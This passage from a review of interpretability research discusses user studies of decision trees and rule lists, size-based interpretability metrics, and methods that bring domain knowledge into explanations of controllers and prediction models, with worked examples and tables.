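Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, asked questions that went beyond tracing. Their participants were 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, who spent about 15 minutes on four models. Two of the models predicted the risk of diabetes. The other two imitated a trained cart-pole controller, one as a decision tree with 15 nodes and the other as a decision set, which is a collection of if–then rules. If several rules in this set apply, the topmost one counts:

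```
if 0.29 < pole angle < 0.86:          left
if -1.29 < cart velocity < -0.43:     left
if 0.43 < cart velocity < 1.29:       left
if -0.34 < cart position < 0.34:      right
otherwise:                            left
```

The instructions told the students that the answers "depend only on the structure of the model, not on any prior knowledge". The students saw a diagram of the cart and pole, but a note said that they didn't need to understand the system. They answered three questions about each controller. For the decision set, these were:

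| Question | Answer | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do if the pole angle is 0.2, the cart velocity 0.5 and the cart position 0.3? | Left | The rule for velocities between 0.43 and 1.29 comes before the rule for position |
| In theory, the action should not depend on the cart's position. Is this true of the model? | No | If no rule above it applies, the rule for position decides between right and left |
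| The physics stays the same if left and right are swapped. Is the model symmetric too? | No | It moves left at a velocity of 0.5 and also at −0.5 |

The questions about position and symmetry both state the physics they rely on. If "cart position" were called x1, a student could still answer by looking for x1 in the rules. Someone who knows mechanics has little advantage, because the researchers had already done the hardest part, identifying these properties as worth checking.

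The students also didn't have to judge whether the rules were any good. The first rule moves the cart left when the pole's angle is clearly positive. This catches the pole if a positive angle means a lean to the left, but makes it fall faster if it means a lean to the right. Judging whether the controller works requires knowing which direction is positive, but answering the questions doesn't.

Bastani and colleagues report that more than half of the students answered every question correctly. On average, students did at least as well with the tree as with the decision set, but the difference was not statistically significant.

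A majority of correct answers to a cart-pole question is weak evidence that students understood the controller. Each question had two possible answers besides "skip", so guessing would be right half the time. The correct answer to the questions about position and symmetry was "no" for both controllers, so a student who suspected that the models had flaws could have got all four right without reading the rules.

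The part on diabetes supplied knowledge in a similar way. In one question, participants read that smoking is known to increase the risk of diabetes, then had to say which patients a programme to help smokers quit should target according to the model. In one of the two models, a rule list, smoking matters only for some patients with high cholesterol, so those patients were the correct answer. A doctor would probably want every smoker to quit, and would have to set their own knowledge aside to answer correctly.

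The difficulty that Bastani and colleagues describe in most detail was in following the structure of a rule list, not in understanding medicine. In the list, patients aged 41 or over who take a certain arthritis drug count as low risk unless they also take a certain painkiller, and the rules further down don't affect them. Only 65% of students recognised this, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about a decision tree. The study is therefore good evidence about which formats make a model's structure easy to follow, but it provides little evidence about whether students could have used the model to learn about diabetes or poles.

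### Should a controller ignore the cart's position?

The statement that the action should not depend on the cart's position is only partly right. Moving the whole system a metre to the right doesn't change how the pole falls, because the equation of motion derived earlier contains the cart's acceleration but not its position. On an endless track, a controller could therefore keep the pole up without using the cart's position.

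In the usual version of the task, however, the cart must also stay near the centre, so the best action depends on the cart's position even though the physics does not. The stable controller derived earlier uses the position to bring the cart back to the centre.

A student who knew this could still answer the question, which was only whether the model had the property. But the wording implies that any use of position is a defect, and a controller may need position to stay on the track. The statement about left and right is safer, as long as the track is equally long on both sides.

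Bastani and colleagues inferred from the two asymmetries how the original controller had learned. In the simulation, the cart always started from a similar position, so its position and velocity were strongly correlated. They think the controller could therefore use one in place of the other. The pole also typically fell left at first, so the controller probably specialised in catching it on that side. They warned that it might perform poorly if the cart started elsewhere or the pole fell the other way.

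This is a good example of what a readable controller can offer, but reading the controller was not enough. Someone also had to know the physics to expect symmetry, and know how the simulation started to explain why the symmetry was missing, whereas the students' task required neither kind of knowledge.

The controller might instead have used position to keep the cart on the track, but the decision set suggests otherwise. When no higher rule applies, it moves the cart to the right near the centre and to the left everywhere else, even when the cart is already far to the left. To stay on the track, the cart would have to move in opposite directions at the two ends. This is only a hint, because the decision set imitates the original controller much less accurately than the tree does. Still, it shows that a reader needs to know the physics to tell a harmful use of position from a useful one.

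### Predicting a car in traffic

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, chose a domain that most people know. Their controller drives a simulated car on a three-lane highway, based on the positions and speeds of the four nearest cars. They recruited 231 people online and gave each of them one of four explanations of how the car decides:

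- a decision tree
- a program made of if–else statements
- a description in ordinary language
- a reworded description with simpler sentences and indentation

Before seeing any explanation, participants watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four short clips, predicted what the car would do next and said how confident they were. Afterwards they did the same kind of task with the explanation. The first set of predictions shows how well people can predict the car's behaviour from the video and their own knowledge of driving. None of the other studies described so far measured how well people predict without an explanation.

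Tambwekar and colleagues gave each prediction 0.2 to 1 point depending on confidence, counted the points as negative if the prediction was wrong, and subtracted the total without an explanation from the total with one. For example, if someone gets one of four predictions right without the explanation and three of four with it, always with a confidence of 0.6, the total rises from −1.2 to 1.2, so the score is 2.4.

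People improved most with the tree. Compared with the reworded text, their scores were about 2.5 points higher with the tree and about 1.4 points higher with the program. When the explanation was available, people with the tree also got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the reworded text. But participants rated the reworded text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, so how useful people find an explanation is a poor guide to how well they can predict with it.

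The results also depended on experience with computer science. Tambwekar and colleagues report that people with little experience scored 2.2 points higher with the reworded text than with the tree, and 1.4 points higher than with the program. These figures may be interaction terms, which describe how much an advantage changes with experience. If so, for people with little experience, the tree's lead over the text would shrink from 2.5 points to about 0.4 and the program's lead would disappear, but the text would not be clearly ahead. Under either interpretation, people with more computing experience benefited more from the tree.

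The questionnaire covered experience with computer science and video games, but Tambwekar and colleagues don't mention asking about driving. Computing experience is knowledge of models rather than of the domain, so the study can't show whether experienced drivers predicted better than people who don't drive. It also can't show whether the tree would have helped as much if the cars had been unlabelled objects, because every version of the explanation used familiar terms.

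Participants' comments suggest that they combined the explanations with what they already expected. One said that the program made them "second guess" their first choice and was not reassuring. Another said that the tree helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision. A third preferred their initial assumptions from the video to the detailed text. People who already expect a car to behave a certain way can use an explanation to correct that expectation, or ignore it.

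The opening video also affected people's opinions of the explanation. Half the participants saw the car reach the finish line and the other half saw it crash, although the same controller was driving in both videos. Those who saw the car succeed had a significantly better attitude towards the explanation, but their predictions were not significantly better.

### Explaining a controller in one's own words

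In all the tests described so far, people gave answers that the researchers could mark right or wrong. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people instead wrote their own explanations of how an AI plays *StarCraft II*, a strategy game about building an army. They first saw the AI play, in most cases with some explanation of its actions. They then predicted its next action in new situations and explained their reasoning, which produced 240 explanations.

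Most of these explanations mentioned a later action that the present one would make possible. One participant wrote, for instance, that the player needs an army to attack and can get one by training marines. Another predicted that the AI would attack next but added that this would be a mistake. Both drew on what they knew about the game, including what marines are for and when an attack makes sense. People could not write such explanations for a controller whose features and actions have no meaningful names, such as one that moves from "F13 > 0.81" to "action 7".

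The researchers used this finding to design explanations that also name the later action. In a further study with 90 people and three scenarios, these explanations led to better results than two older kinds. Asking people to explain a controller freely seems a better way to find out what domain knowledge they use than asking them to trace it. But free explanations are harder to score, and a plausible one may still be wrong about the controller.

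Researchers can also teach participants the domain before testing them. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants observed two AI agents searching for victims after a simulated disaster. After a tutorial on how the simulated world works, participants judged whether explanations of the agents' behaviour were reasonable and helpful, and predicted the agents' next moves. Such a tutorial makes participants less likely to fail only because they don't know what rubble does in the simulation. The results therefore apply to readers who have had the same introduction.

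### Recipes and prescriptions for aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied which kinds of complexity make a set of rules hard to use. Prior knowledge could distort the results, because a familiar rule may be easy to apply however long it is, so the researchers told participants that the rules described aliens. One version covered what an alien likes to eat in different situations, such as at the weekend or when laughing, and the other covered which medicines help an alien with certain symptoms.

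Both versions had the same logical structure. The drug names were invented, but each began with the same letter as its type, so the antibiotics had names like "Aerove" and "Adenon". This was meant to make them about as easy to handle as the names of foods. An on-screen list also showed which items belonged to which type. Participants were told that every question was about a different alien, so that they wouldn't carry over conclusions from one question to the next.

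Participants did three kinds of task. They chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules, checked whether a suggested one did, or worked out whether the answer would change if one symptom or situation were different. Lage and colleagues varied the complexity of the rules in several ways. One was to add intermediate concepts, which they called cognitive chunks. An invented example shows the two forms this can take:

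```
With a name:      croaky = sneezing or hoarse
                  if croaky and anxious: antibiotics

Without a name:   if (sneezing or hoarse) and anxious: antibiotics
```

The table shows roughly how many more seconds people took to answer correctly with the most complex version tested than with the simplest, for each kind of complexity. Each figure is the published effect of one additional item multiplied by the range tested.

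| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 rules | 9 | 8 |
| From 2 to 5 terms in each rule's output | 7 | 5 |
| From 1 to 5 intermediate concepts | 24 | 24 |
| From 2 to 5 appearances of the relevant features | 6 | 3 |

Intermediate concepts slowed people down the most, and the effect of repeated features was too small to distinguish from chance. Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people spent longer on difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. People were generally slowest and least accurate on questions about what would change if one feature were different.

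The researchers had expected names to help, but people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the intermediate concepts had names. The invented domains may matter most here, because a name saves effort when the reader already knows what it stands for. Lage and colleagues mention that the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, which only works for people who have heard of these agencies. A doctor doesn't need to look up "hypertension", but everyone has to look up "croaky" in the example above. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result changes when the concepts are more familiar. Until someone does, it would be risky to conclude that models for experts should avoid named concepts.

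Asking about aliens gave the researchers a great deal of control, because nobody could get an answer right by knowing medicine or wrong by disagreeing with the model. The effects of complexity were similar for medicines and recipes, although mistakes with medicines would be far more serious. But both domains were invented, so this similarity doesn't show that the results carry over to a domain people know.

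Familiar words may also have reintroduced some expectations. A participant might expect an alien with a sore throat to need antibiotics, much as some people in the income experiment seemed to have expectations about "feature A". Lage and colleagues shuffled the terms whenever they reused a set of rules, which should have kept such expectations from consistently helping or hurting participants.

More importantly, nobody could notice a problem like the asthma branch in the pneumonia model, because there are no facts about alien medicine for the rules to contradict. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that further work has to connect their tasks to real ones, such as finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model.

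Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The tasks therefore required considerable skill with logical rules, even though they required no domain knowledge. A doctor who knows a lot about medicine might fail the practice questions but still be able to find errors in a real medical model.

### Size as a substitute for understanding

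Many researchers who build interpretable controllers don't test them on people. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) say this is because user studies are expensive and there is no agreed definition of interpretability. They criticise earlier work for simply counting the nodes of a tree, because a reader who traces one decision follows only a single path.

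They propose two measures that a computer can take instead. They rewrote about 40,000 controllers as plain Python programs, without loops or other shortcuts, and measured how long each takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. Time is a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and size for the effort of reading the whole controller. Trees were faster than neural networks, but some networks were smaller than trees. This agrees with Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to follow than a deep tree.

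Both measures concern what Bearth and colleagues call model interpretability, and neither takes account of whether readers understand the variables. An example from the paper shows what this leaves out. The controller calculates three values and takes the action with the highest one:

```
action 0:    0.969·s[0] − 30.830·s[1] + 0.575
action 1:   −0.205·s[0] + 22.592·s[1] − 0.63
action 2:   −0.763·s[0] +  8.237·s[1] + 0.054
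```

This is a controller for mountain car, a test problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to build speed by rolling back and forth in a valley. The variable s[0] is the car's position and s[1] is its velocity. Action 0 pushes left, 1 does nothing and 2 pushes right.

Suppose the car is at −0.5, close to the bottom of the valley. If it is moving right at 0.02, the three values are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the controller pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the controller pushes left. In both cases it pushes the car the way it is already going, much as a child pumps a swing. A reader who knows what the variables and actions mean can understand this strategy from the two calculations, but a reader without that knowledge can only get the two answers right.

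Changing s[0] to "position" and s[1] to "velocity" would make the controller much easier to understand. It would also add 24 characters to the formulas and make them no faster to compute. Judged by size and time, the version with labels would therefore be slightly worse.

Researchers still commonly measure a tree's interpretability by counting its parts. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, count leaves, the endpoints that specify an action. One of their methods runs a controller, counts how often it uses each part of the tree, and removes the least-used parts. It keeps the smaller tree if performance doesn't fall too far. One such step cut a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without worsening its performance.

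Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the content of a tree may matter more than its size, and that people might find a larger tree more readable if its attributes are easy to understand. They call for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

Pruning could also remove a branch that a knowledgeable reader would look for, such as one that stops the cart from drifting off the track. The benchmark's attempts may be too short for the controller to use such a branch often.

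*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) makes a similar argument. To help electricity grid operators, it recommends a single decision tree over a random forest, which combines many trees. It describes the tree as "directly inspectable", partly because the tree is compact. Another reason concerns meaning. The top of the tree tests how parts of the grid are connected, and operators could translate these tests into rules for their work.

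The same tree allowed an overload in one of the simulated scenarios, and the paper recommends additional safeguards before anyone relies on it. A useful test would be to show grid operators the tree and see whether they can find this weakness. Asking them to trace its decisions would not be enough, since they could follow every branch correctly and still miss the overload.

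## How do explanation methods bring domain knowledge in?

Most methods for explaining a prediction, including feature importance and counterfactuals, add no domain knowledge. They name features, and the reader has to know what the names mean.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. A chart of feature importance might show that the applicant's ratio of debt to income counted most. A counterfactual might show that the model would have approved the loan if this ratio had been 0.30 instead of 0.45. The applicant still has to know what the bank counts as debt, whether 0.30 is unusual, and whether paying off a credit card would be enough. A program could produce both explanations without any information about what the feature means.

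Developers can instead build knowledge into the explanation or the model. They can choose which tests a decision tree may use, how to group its features, or which example cases an explanation is based on, or they can have a language model write the rules.

### Better tests for a decision tree

*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that turns a controller into a decision tree and lets an engineer suggest the tests in the tree. One example is a cruise control that must never hit the car in front but should otherwise stay close to it. Each state consists of the speeds of the two cars and the distance between them. The car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and a state can allow more than one of these actions. Another program had already worked out which actions are safe in each of about 300,000 states and stored them in a 418-megabyte table.

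The program builds the tree in three steps:

1. If all the states in the table allow the same actions, make a leaf with those actions.
2. Otherwise, score each candidate test by how well it separates states that allow different actions.
3. Split the table with the best test and repeat the procedure on both parts.

The usual score is entropy, the sum of −p·log₂(p) over the distinct sets of actions, where p is the share of states with that set. If two states allow only braking and two allow everything, the entropy is 1. A test that separates the two kinds reduces it to 0, but it stays at 1 if each side of the test gets one state of each kind.

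Standard tests compare one state variable, or a weighted sum of several, with a constant. With these, the cruise control needed a tree of 987 nodes. Ashok and colleagues then worked out better tests by hand from an equation in elementary physics. If v_o is the speed of the car with the cruise control, v_f is the speed of the car in front, and a_o and a_f are their accelerations, the distance d changes over t seconds to

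```
d_new = d + (v_f − v_o)·t + 0.5·(a_f − a_o)·t²
```

In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can until it reaches its minimum speed. Accelerating is safe if, in that case, the car behind can accelerate for one step, brake until it also reaches the minimum speed, and still be farther from the car in front than the safety margin.

In this model, cars accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² and their minimum speed is −6 m/s, so they can reverse. If a step lasts one second, the distance left after accelerating works out as

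```
d + ((v_f + 6)² − (v_o + 6)²)/4 − 2·(v_o + 6) − 2
```

For holding the speed, the terms after the fraction become −(v_o + 6). With a safety margin of 5 metres, the controller would need these distances:

| Own speed (m/s) | Speed of car in front (m/s) | Distance needed to accelerate (m) | Distance needed to hold speed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 27 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 39 | 21 |
| 10 | 4 | 78 | 60 |

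The safe distance depends on the squares of both speeds, so a tree of standard tests has to approximate a curved boundary in many small steps. A tree with tests based on the physics needs only 11 nodes. Its first test checks whether accelerating is safe, and the next checks whether holding the speed is safe. The rest deal with the minimum and maximum speeds.

| Form of the controller | Size | Keeps every safe action |
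|---|---|---|
| Table | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Tree with standard tests | 987 nodes | Yes |
| Tree with tests from physics | 11 nodes | Yes |
| Tree that may drop safe actions | 3 nodes | No |

The 3-node tree is the smallest, but it only slows the car to its minimum speed, which is safe but useless for keeping up with traffic. Without using any domain knowledge, the program also shrank a cart-pole controller to 7 nodes by dropping allowed actions, so a small tree alone doesn't show that its builder understood the system.

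Engineers don't have to supply a finished formula. They can enter a template such as

```
d + (v_o − v_f)·c0 > c1
```

and let the program fit c0 to the data and try a few given values for c1. They can also choose each test by hand after seeing its score. Even knowing what type of feature a column contains helps. If a table codes red as 0, blue as 1 and green as 2, a standard tree can contain the test "colour ≤ 1", which means little to a reader. Once the engineer marks colour as a category, the program can group red with green instead.

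The drop from 987 nodes to 11 comes from a single example in which people had already done the derivation. Ashok and colleagues didn't test the tree on readers. The tree has few nodes partly because each test is long, and a reader who has never thought about braking distances might find the formula harder than a dozen simple comparisons. An engineer who knows why the speeds are squared would probably have less trouble with it. Lage and colleagues found that unfamiliar intermediate concepts slowed people down more than extra rules did.

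Ashok and colleagues do report one practical benefit of the small tree, which helped them find a bug in the model of the two cars. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the program's first version, describes such a discovery, in which a small tree made the car slow down when the car in front was far away, which nobody had intended. Noticing this took only everyday knowledge of driving, but nobody could have noticed it in a table of 300,000 lines.

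### Grouping features that belong together

Many explanation methods train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate a complex one. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the complex model. Fidelity is one measure of faithfulness, and it differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth.

In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain a model that predicts whether US unemployment will fall from one month to the next. The data contain 134 economic indicators, many of which measure nearly the same thing. The researchers started from TREPAN, an older method that builds a surrogate tree. TREPAN creates extra examples and labels them with the complex model's outputs, so that even the lower parts of the tree are based on enough data. Each split can combine several tests, such as requiring three conditions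 to hold at once.

TREPAN can mix unrelated indicators in the same split. It can also choose arbitrarily between closely correlated indicators, the same problem that made the superconductor model's weights hard to interpret. In one tree, a branch tested growth in civilian employment while its neighbour tested growth in jobs outside farming. These two indicators are so closely correlated that either would have worked, but a reader might still look for a reason behind the difference.

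Renard and colleagues used the eight groups of features that economists had defined in the dataset's documentation, such as the labour market, housing and prices. For each split, their program finds the best combination of tests within each group, then keeps the group whose combination separates the cases best. Every split therefore has a topic, so a reader can first see that the model relies mainly on the labour market, then look at which indicators it uses. If no expert has defined groups, the program can form them from features whose correlation is at least 0.9.

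The complex model was right 82% of the time. The table gives the accuracy and fidelity of the surrogates.

| Tests per split | Groups from experts | Groups from correlations | No groups (TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% accurate, 65% fidelity | 68%, 71% | 75%, 74% |
| 3 | 69%, 76% | 72%, 75% | 68%, 72% |
| 5 | 71%, 73% | 70%, 71% | 67%, 71% |

The results varied so much between parts of the data that most of these differences could be due to chance. With one test per split, the expert groups seem to make results worse, but grouping alone can't be the reason, because a single feature always belongs to some group. A more likely cause is that the program can use each group only once on any path through the tree, a restriction Renard and colleagues mention. After one test on the labour market, the program can't use any other employment indicator further down that path.

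Renard and colleagues relied on economic experts' judgement to conclude that the grouped trees are easier to understand. They ran no user study, so they can't show whether readers would learn more from these trees or only find them tidier.

### Preferring general concepts

In *TREPAN Reloaded* (2019), Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues also modified TREPAN, and they did test the result on people. They used an ontology, a formal map of a domain's concepts and the relations between them. In their loan example, "gender" is a kind of quality, "male" and "female" are kinds of gender, and a "loan applicant" is a person who has applied for a loan.

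They assumed that people find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones. To measure how specific a feature is, they count the concepts that fall under it and compare this with the number in the whole ontology:

```
specificity = 1 − log(concepts under the feature) / log(all concepts)
adjusted gain = (1 − specificity) × information gain
```

Information gain is the drop in entropy that a test produces. The loan example has 13 concepts. Four of them fall under "gender": gender itself, male, female and an empty concept that falls under everything. Only the concept itself and the empty one fall under "loan applicant". Gender therefore has a specificity of 0.46 and loan applicant 0.73, so a test on gender keeps 54% of its information gain and a test on being a loan applicant keeps 27%. To be chosen over the gender test, the loan applicant test needs twice the information gain.

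For the online study, Confalonieri and colleagues trained neural networks on records of heart patients and loan applications, and wrote an ontology of nearly 30 concepts for each domain. They extracted trees with the original method and with their own. They grouped the trees into small (up to 10 tests), medium (11 to 20) and large (21 to 30), since size alone could make a tree harder to use. They measured how accurately and quickly people answered questions with the trees, how confident people were, and how understandable they found each tree.

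The trees built with the ontology were easier to understand than those built without it, and they imitated the networks almost as well. This is better evidence than expert opinion because it includes how well people could use the trees.

The study provides weaker evidence for the assumption behind the method. The formula measures how general a concept is within an ontology, not how familiar it is to people. If the ontology lists nothing under "age", age counts as highly specific, although everyone knows what it means. The formula's result would also depend on how finely the ontology divides each concept. As in other studies where people can trace a tree, good answers don't prove that participants understood heart disease or lending any better.

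### Realistic cases for comparison

Some methods explain a single prediction by making small changes to the case and seeing how the output changes. LIME, for example, fits a simpler model to the outputs for many altered versions of the case. If the method changes each feature independently, many of these versions may be impossible.

Take an invented model that scores how likely a ship is to be fishing, based on its average speed over the past hour and the distance it covered in that hour:

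```
score = 10·speed − 8·distance
```

A model gives a score of 12 to a ship that averages 6 knots for an hour and so covers 6 nautical miles. A ship that averages 7 knots for an hour covers 7 miles and scores 14. Raising the speed to 7 knots but leaving the distance at 6 miles gives a score of 22, which makes speed seem to matter much more than it does for real ships. Someone who knows how speed and distance are related can write a program that always changes them together. The explanation for real ships is then that each extra knot adds 2 points.

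Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI*, use expert knowledge at two stages. While developers build the model, experts use interactive charts to turn raw data into more meaningful features. Later, the explanation method explains a prediction using artificial neighbours of the case that are consistent with what the experts know about the domain. Neither stage requires changes to the learning or explanation algorithms.

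Cappuccio and colleagues tried this on models that predict COVID-19 incidence and classify the movements of ships. They report that the models agreed better with expert reasoning and that the neighbours were of better quality. They also explored using language models to help experts write the programs that generate neighbours, which could make the approach practical for experts who don't program. However, an explanation can agree better with experts without describing the model more accurately, and vice versa.

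### Language models that write the rules

A language model is trained on a lot of text about pendulums, loans and diseases, so it can contribute domain knowledge without an expert. It can also write a simple model as a short program. In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) used a language model to find controllers. They repeatedly gave it two of the best programs so far and asked for an improved version. A simulator scored each new program, and the search kept the good ones. One run produced around 10,000 programs and took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor.

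In one task, a motor has to swing a hanging pendulum upright, but it's too weak to lift the pendulum in one go. Bosio and Mueller write the best controller as

```
if the pendulum is within 0.5 radians of upright:   5·θ − 0.9·θ'
otherwise:                                        full torque in the direction of motion
```

Here θ is the angle from upright and θ' is the angular velocity. A reader who knows some physics can recognise both parts. The first pushes in the direction of motion, which adds energy with every swing, as in the mountain-car controller. The formula used near the top is meant to balance the pendulum.

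The same reader can also find a mistake in the formula. With the signs in Bosio and Mueller's equation of motion, the term 5·θ pushes a leaning pendulum further over. Their printed program reverses the sign of the angle first, so the program probably works and only the formula is wrong.

In the other task, a moving cup has to catch a ball on a string. The best program referred to its eight state variables only as obs[0] to obs[7], and Bosio and Mueller later added a comment that names the variables. They knew that the cup can't move more than 0.25 units from the centre, so they could remove tests for positions beyond 0.8. They also watched the cup in action, noticed that the ball often hit its side, and added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is well above it. In 10,000 simulated attempts, the edited program failed to catch the ball far less often than the original.

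This shows that people who know a system well can improve such a program. But Bosio and Mueller had set up the task themselves and found the fault by watching the cup rather than reading the code. They suggest user studies but didn't run any. They also didn't measure how much of the result came from the language model's knowledge and how much from testing thousands of candidates.

### What happens when the names are hidden

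*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) measures the effect of this knowledge. A language model writes one rule at a time. In each round, it receives up to 100 training examples, chosen mainly from those that the earlier rules handle badly. A separate program then tests the new rule on all the training data and keeps or discards it. The finished set of rules makes predictions without the language model.

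In one run, the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The first rule covered married people aged 30 or over who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked at least 40 hours a week. The language model had added the age condition after a check showed that it removed a quarter of the weight of wrongly covered people without losing anyone correctly covered. Each rule gets a weight of roughly

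```
0.5 · log(share of examples correctly covered / share wrongly covered)
```

The shares were 0.141 and 0.016, which gives a weight of about 1.04 after a small correction that prevents division by zero. To classify a person, the program adds up the weights of all the rules that apply, plus a starting value. It predicts a high income if the total is positive.

Kumar and colleagues then replaced the names of the datasets, features, categories and outcomes with codes such as "a01" and "v2". The numbers and the split between training and test data stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions with 250 training examples, averaged over ten runs, with the standard error after each ±.

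| What the rules predict | Error with names | Error without names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether water is safe to drink | 38.8% | 42.1% | +3.3 ± 1.2 |
| Whether a customer leaves a phone company | 22.2% | 24.9% | +2.7 ± 0.4 |
| Whether a defendant reoffends | 33.5% | 36.0% | +2.5 ± 0.5 |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 17.6% | 19.7% | +2.2 ± 0.3 |
| Whether a bank's client subscribes | 11.3% | 12.4% | +1.1 ± 0.3 |
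| Whether a borrower repays within two years | 33.1% | 33.3% | +0.2 ± 0.6 |
| Whether a patient has a stroke | 6.1% | 5.4% | −0.6 ± 0.3 |
| Whether a student goes to college | 19.0% | 16.8% | −2.2 ± 1.1 |
| Average | 22.7% | 23.8% | +1.1 ± 0.2 |

An older method that searches for rules statistically, without using the meaning of names, had an average error of 23.1%. The language model did slightly better than that when it saw the names and slightly worse when it didn't, which supports Kumar and colleagues' view that the model's advantage comes from background knowledge.

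The effect is small, and the results on individual datasets need careful interpretation. Several other methods had an error of exactly 4.9% on strokes in every run, presumably the error from predicting that nobody has a stroke. Both versions of the rules did worse, so the improvement without names may only mean fewer false alarms. For drinking water, calling every sample unsafe would apparently give an error of about 39%. The rules written with names barely beat this, and those written without names did worse. Names may have helped there by keeping the language model from finding patterns in noise.

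On the college dataset, the statistical search had an error of 17.2%. The language model did about as well without names and worse with them, though this could be chance. It may have relied on generalizations about who goes to college that didn't fit the students in the dataset. If so, its mistake was like that of the students with the cherry tree, who relied too much on familiar names.

Hiding the names may also have removed more than general knowledge. These datasets are well known, and the language model's training data may have included some of them, or discussions of them. Without the names, the model would have been less able to recognise them.

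### The builder's knowledge and the reader's

The increase of 1.1 points measures how much names help the builder of a model, but not how much they help a reader, because nobody read the rules. When printing the rules, Kumar and colleagues could have put the real labels back into those written without names, or replaced the labels with codes in those written with names. Neither change would have affected the test error, but either could have made a great difference to a reader.

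A study of both effects would need four groups of readers. Half would get rules from a builder who saw the feature names, and half from one who didn't. Within each half, some readers would see the names and others only codes. The study could also show whether readers trust a knowledgeable builder's rules more, even when those rules are wrong. This seems likely, because a builder who shares the reader's beliefs will tend to choose features the reader expects.

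Language models can add to this trust by explaining their rules. The rule for high incomes came with a comment that it covered people with "High education, married, and consistent work hours". The comment is easy to understand, but it adds no evidence that the rule is right.

A readable rule also doesn't show where it came from. Kumar and colleagues asked several coding agents, which are language models that can run programs, to build classifiers from the same data. In 10 of its 24 runs, an agent called Sol installed standard machine-learning software. In one of those runs, it trained an ordinary decision tree and copied the splits into if–then rules. A reader might have thought these rules came from expert reasoning about loans. When Kumar and colleagues explicitly banned this, the agent's average error on seven of the datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

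### When an explanation agrees too well with experts

All these methods favour tests, groups or cases that make sense to experts. The main objection is that they may hide where a model departs from what experts believe, which is often where a reader most needs to look. Chen and colleagues' proof implies that readers who have only an explanation of the model need their own intuitions to find errors. But those intuitions can't help if the explanation leaves out whatever would conflict with them.

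Confalonieri and colleagues' formula, for example, sets the gain of any feature missing from the ontology to zero, so the tree can't use that feature, however much the neural network relies on it. Suppose a network refuses loans to everyone with a low income and, because of an accident in the data, to everyone who applied through branch 7. If the ontology doesn't include branches, the tree will show only the rule about income, and a loan officer would find the tree entirely reasonable.

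Realistic neighbours can have a similar effect. In the ship example, changing speed and distance together gives the right answer for real ships, but it hides that the model combines two large and opposite weights. If a faulty sensor reported 7 knots for a ship that had covered only 6 miles, the score would jump by 10 points. An engineer who wants to know how the model behaves on bad data needs the unrealistic cases as well.

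One response is to measure an explanation's fidelity to the model separately from how sensible it looks. Confalonieri et al. and Renard et al. both report fidelity. In about a quarter of cases, even the most faithful of the economic trees disagreed with the model it was supposed to explain. A reader who finds such a tree convincing still knows little about what the model does in those cases.

High average fidelity can also be misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan applicants came through branch 7, and 20 of these had low incomes. The tree based on income disagrees with the model only on the other 30, so its fidelity is 97% overall but only 40% for branch 7. Developers therefore also need to measure fidelity within groups, including groups defined by features that the explanation leaves out. They don't need to know in advance which feature matters, because they can look for something those 30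 applicants have in common.

Another reply is to use knowledge only in ways that can't change the model's behaviour. The 11-node tree for the cruise control allows the same actions as the original table in every state. If an engineer suggests a test based on a false belief, the program either leaves it out or adds further tests to correct for it, so the mistake can enlarge the tree but can't change which actions it allows. This works because the program can check every state in the table. Most prediction models have too many possible inputs to check them all, and even an exact tree reproduces any errors in the table.

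Developers can also avoid surrogates. The rules in Kumar and colleagues' study and the programs in Bosio and Mueller's are the models themselves, so they cannot misrepresent another model. Mistaken beliefs can still enter, but they affect the predictions, so developers can detect the damage by testing the rules on new data. In the college dataset, such a test raised the suspicion that names had done harm. It would not reveal a false belief that both the training and test data support, such as the belief that patients with asthma are safe.

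The program for controllers can also show where a controller departs from expert belief. An engineer can set it to use automatically generated tests only where none of the engineer's own tests can split the remaining states. Any automatic test in the finished tree then shows where the engineer's tests were not enough to account for the controller. Ashok and colleagues introduced this setting to make trees more readable, and nobody seems to have checked whether it helps people find errors.

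## Does expertise help people catch a model's mistakes?

In two published cases, people who could read a medical model and had access to medical knowledge found a pattern that could have harmed patients. Controlled experiments are less encouraging, partly because people who know a domain can also think of reasons why an error makes sense.

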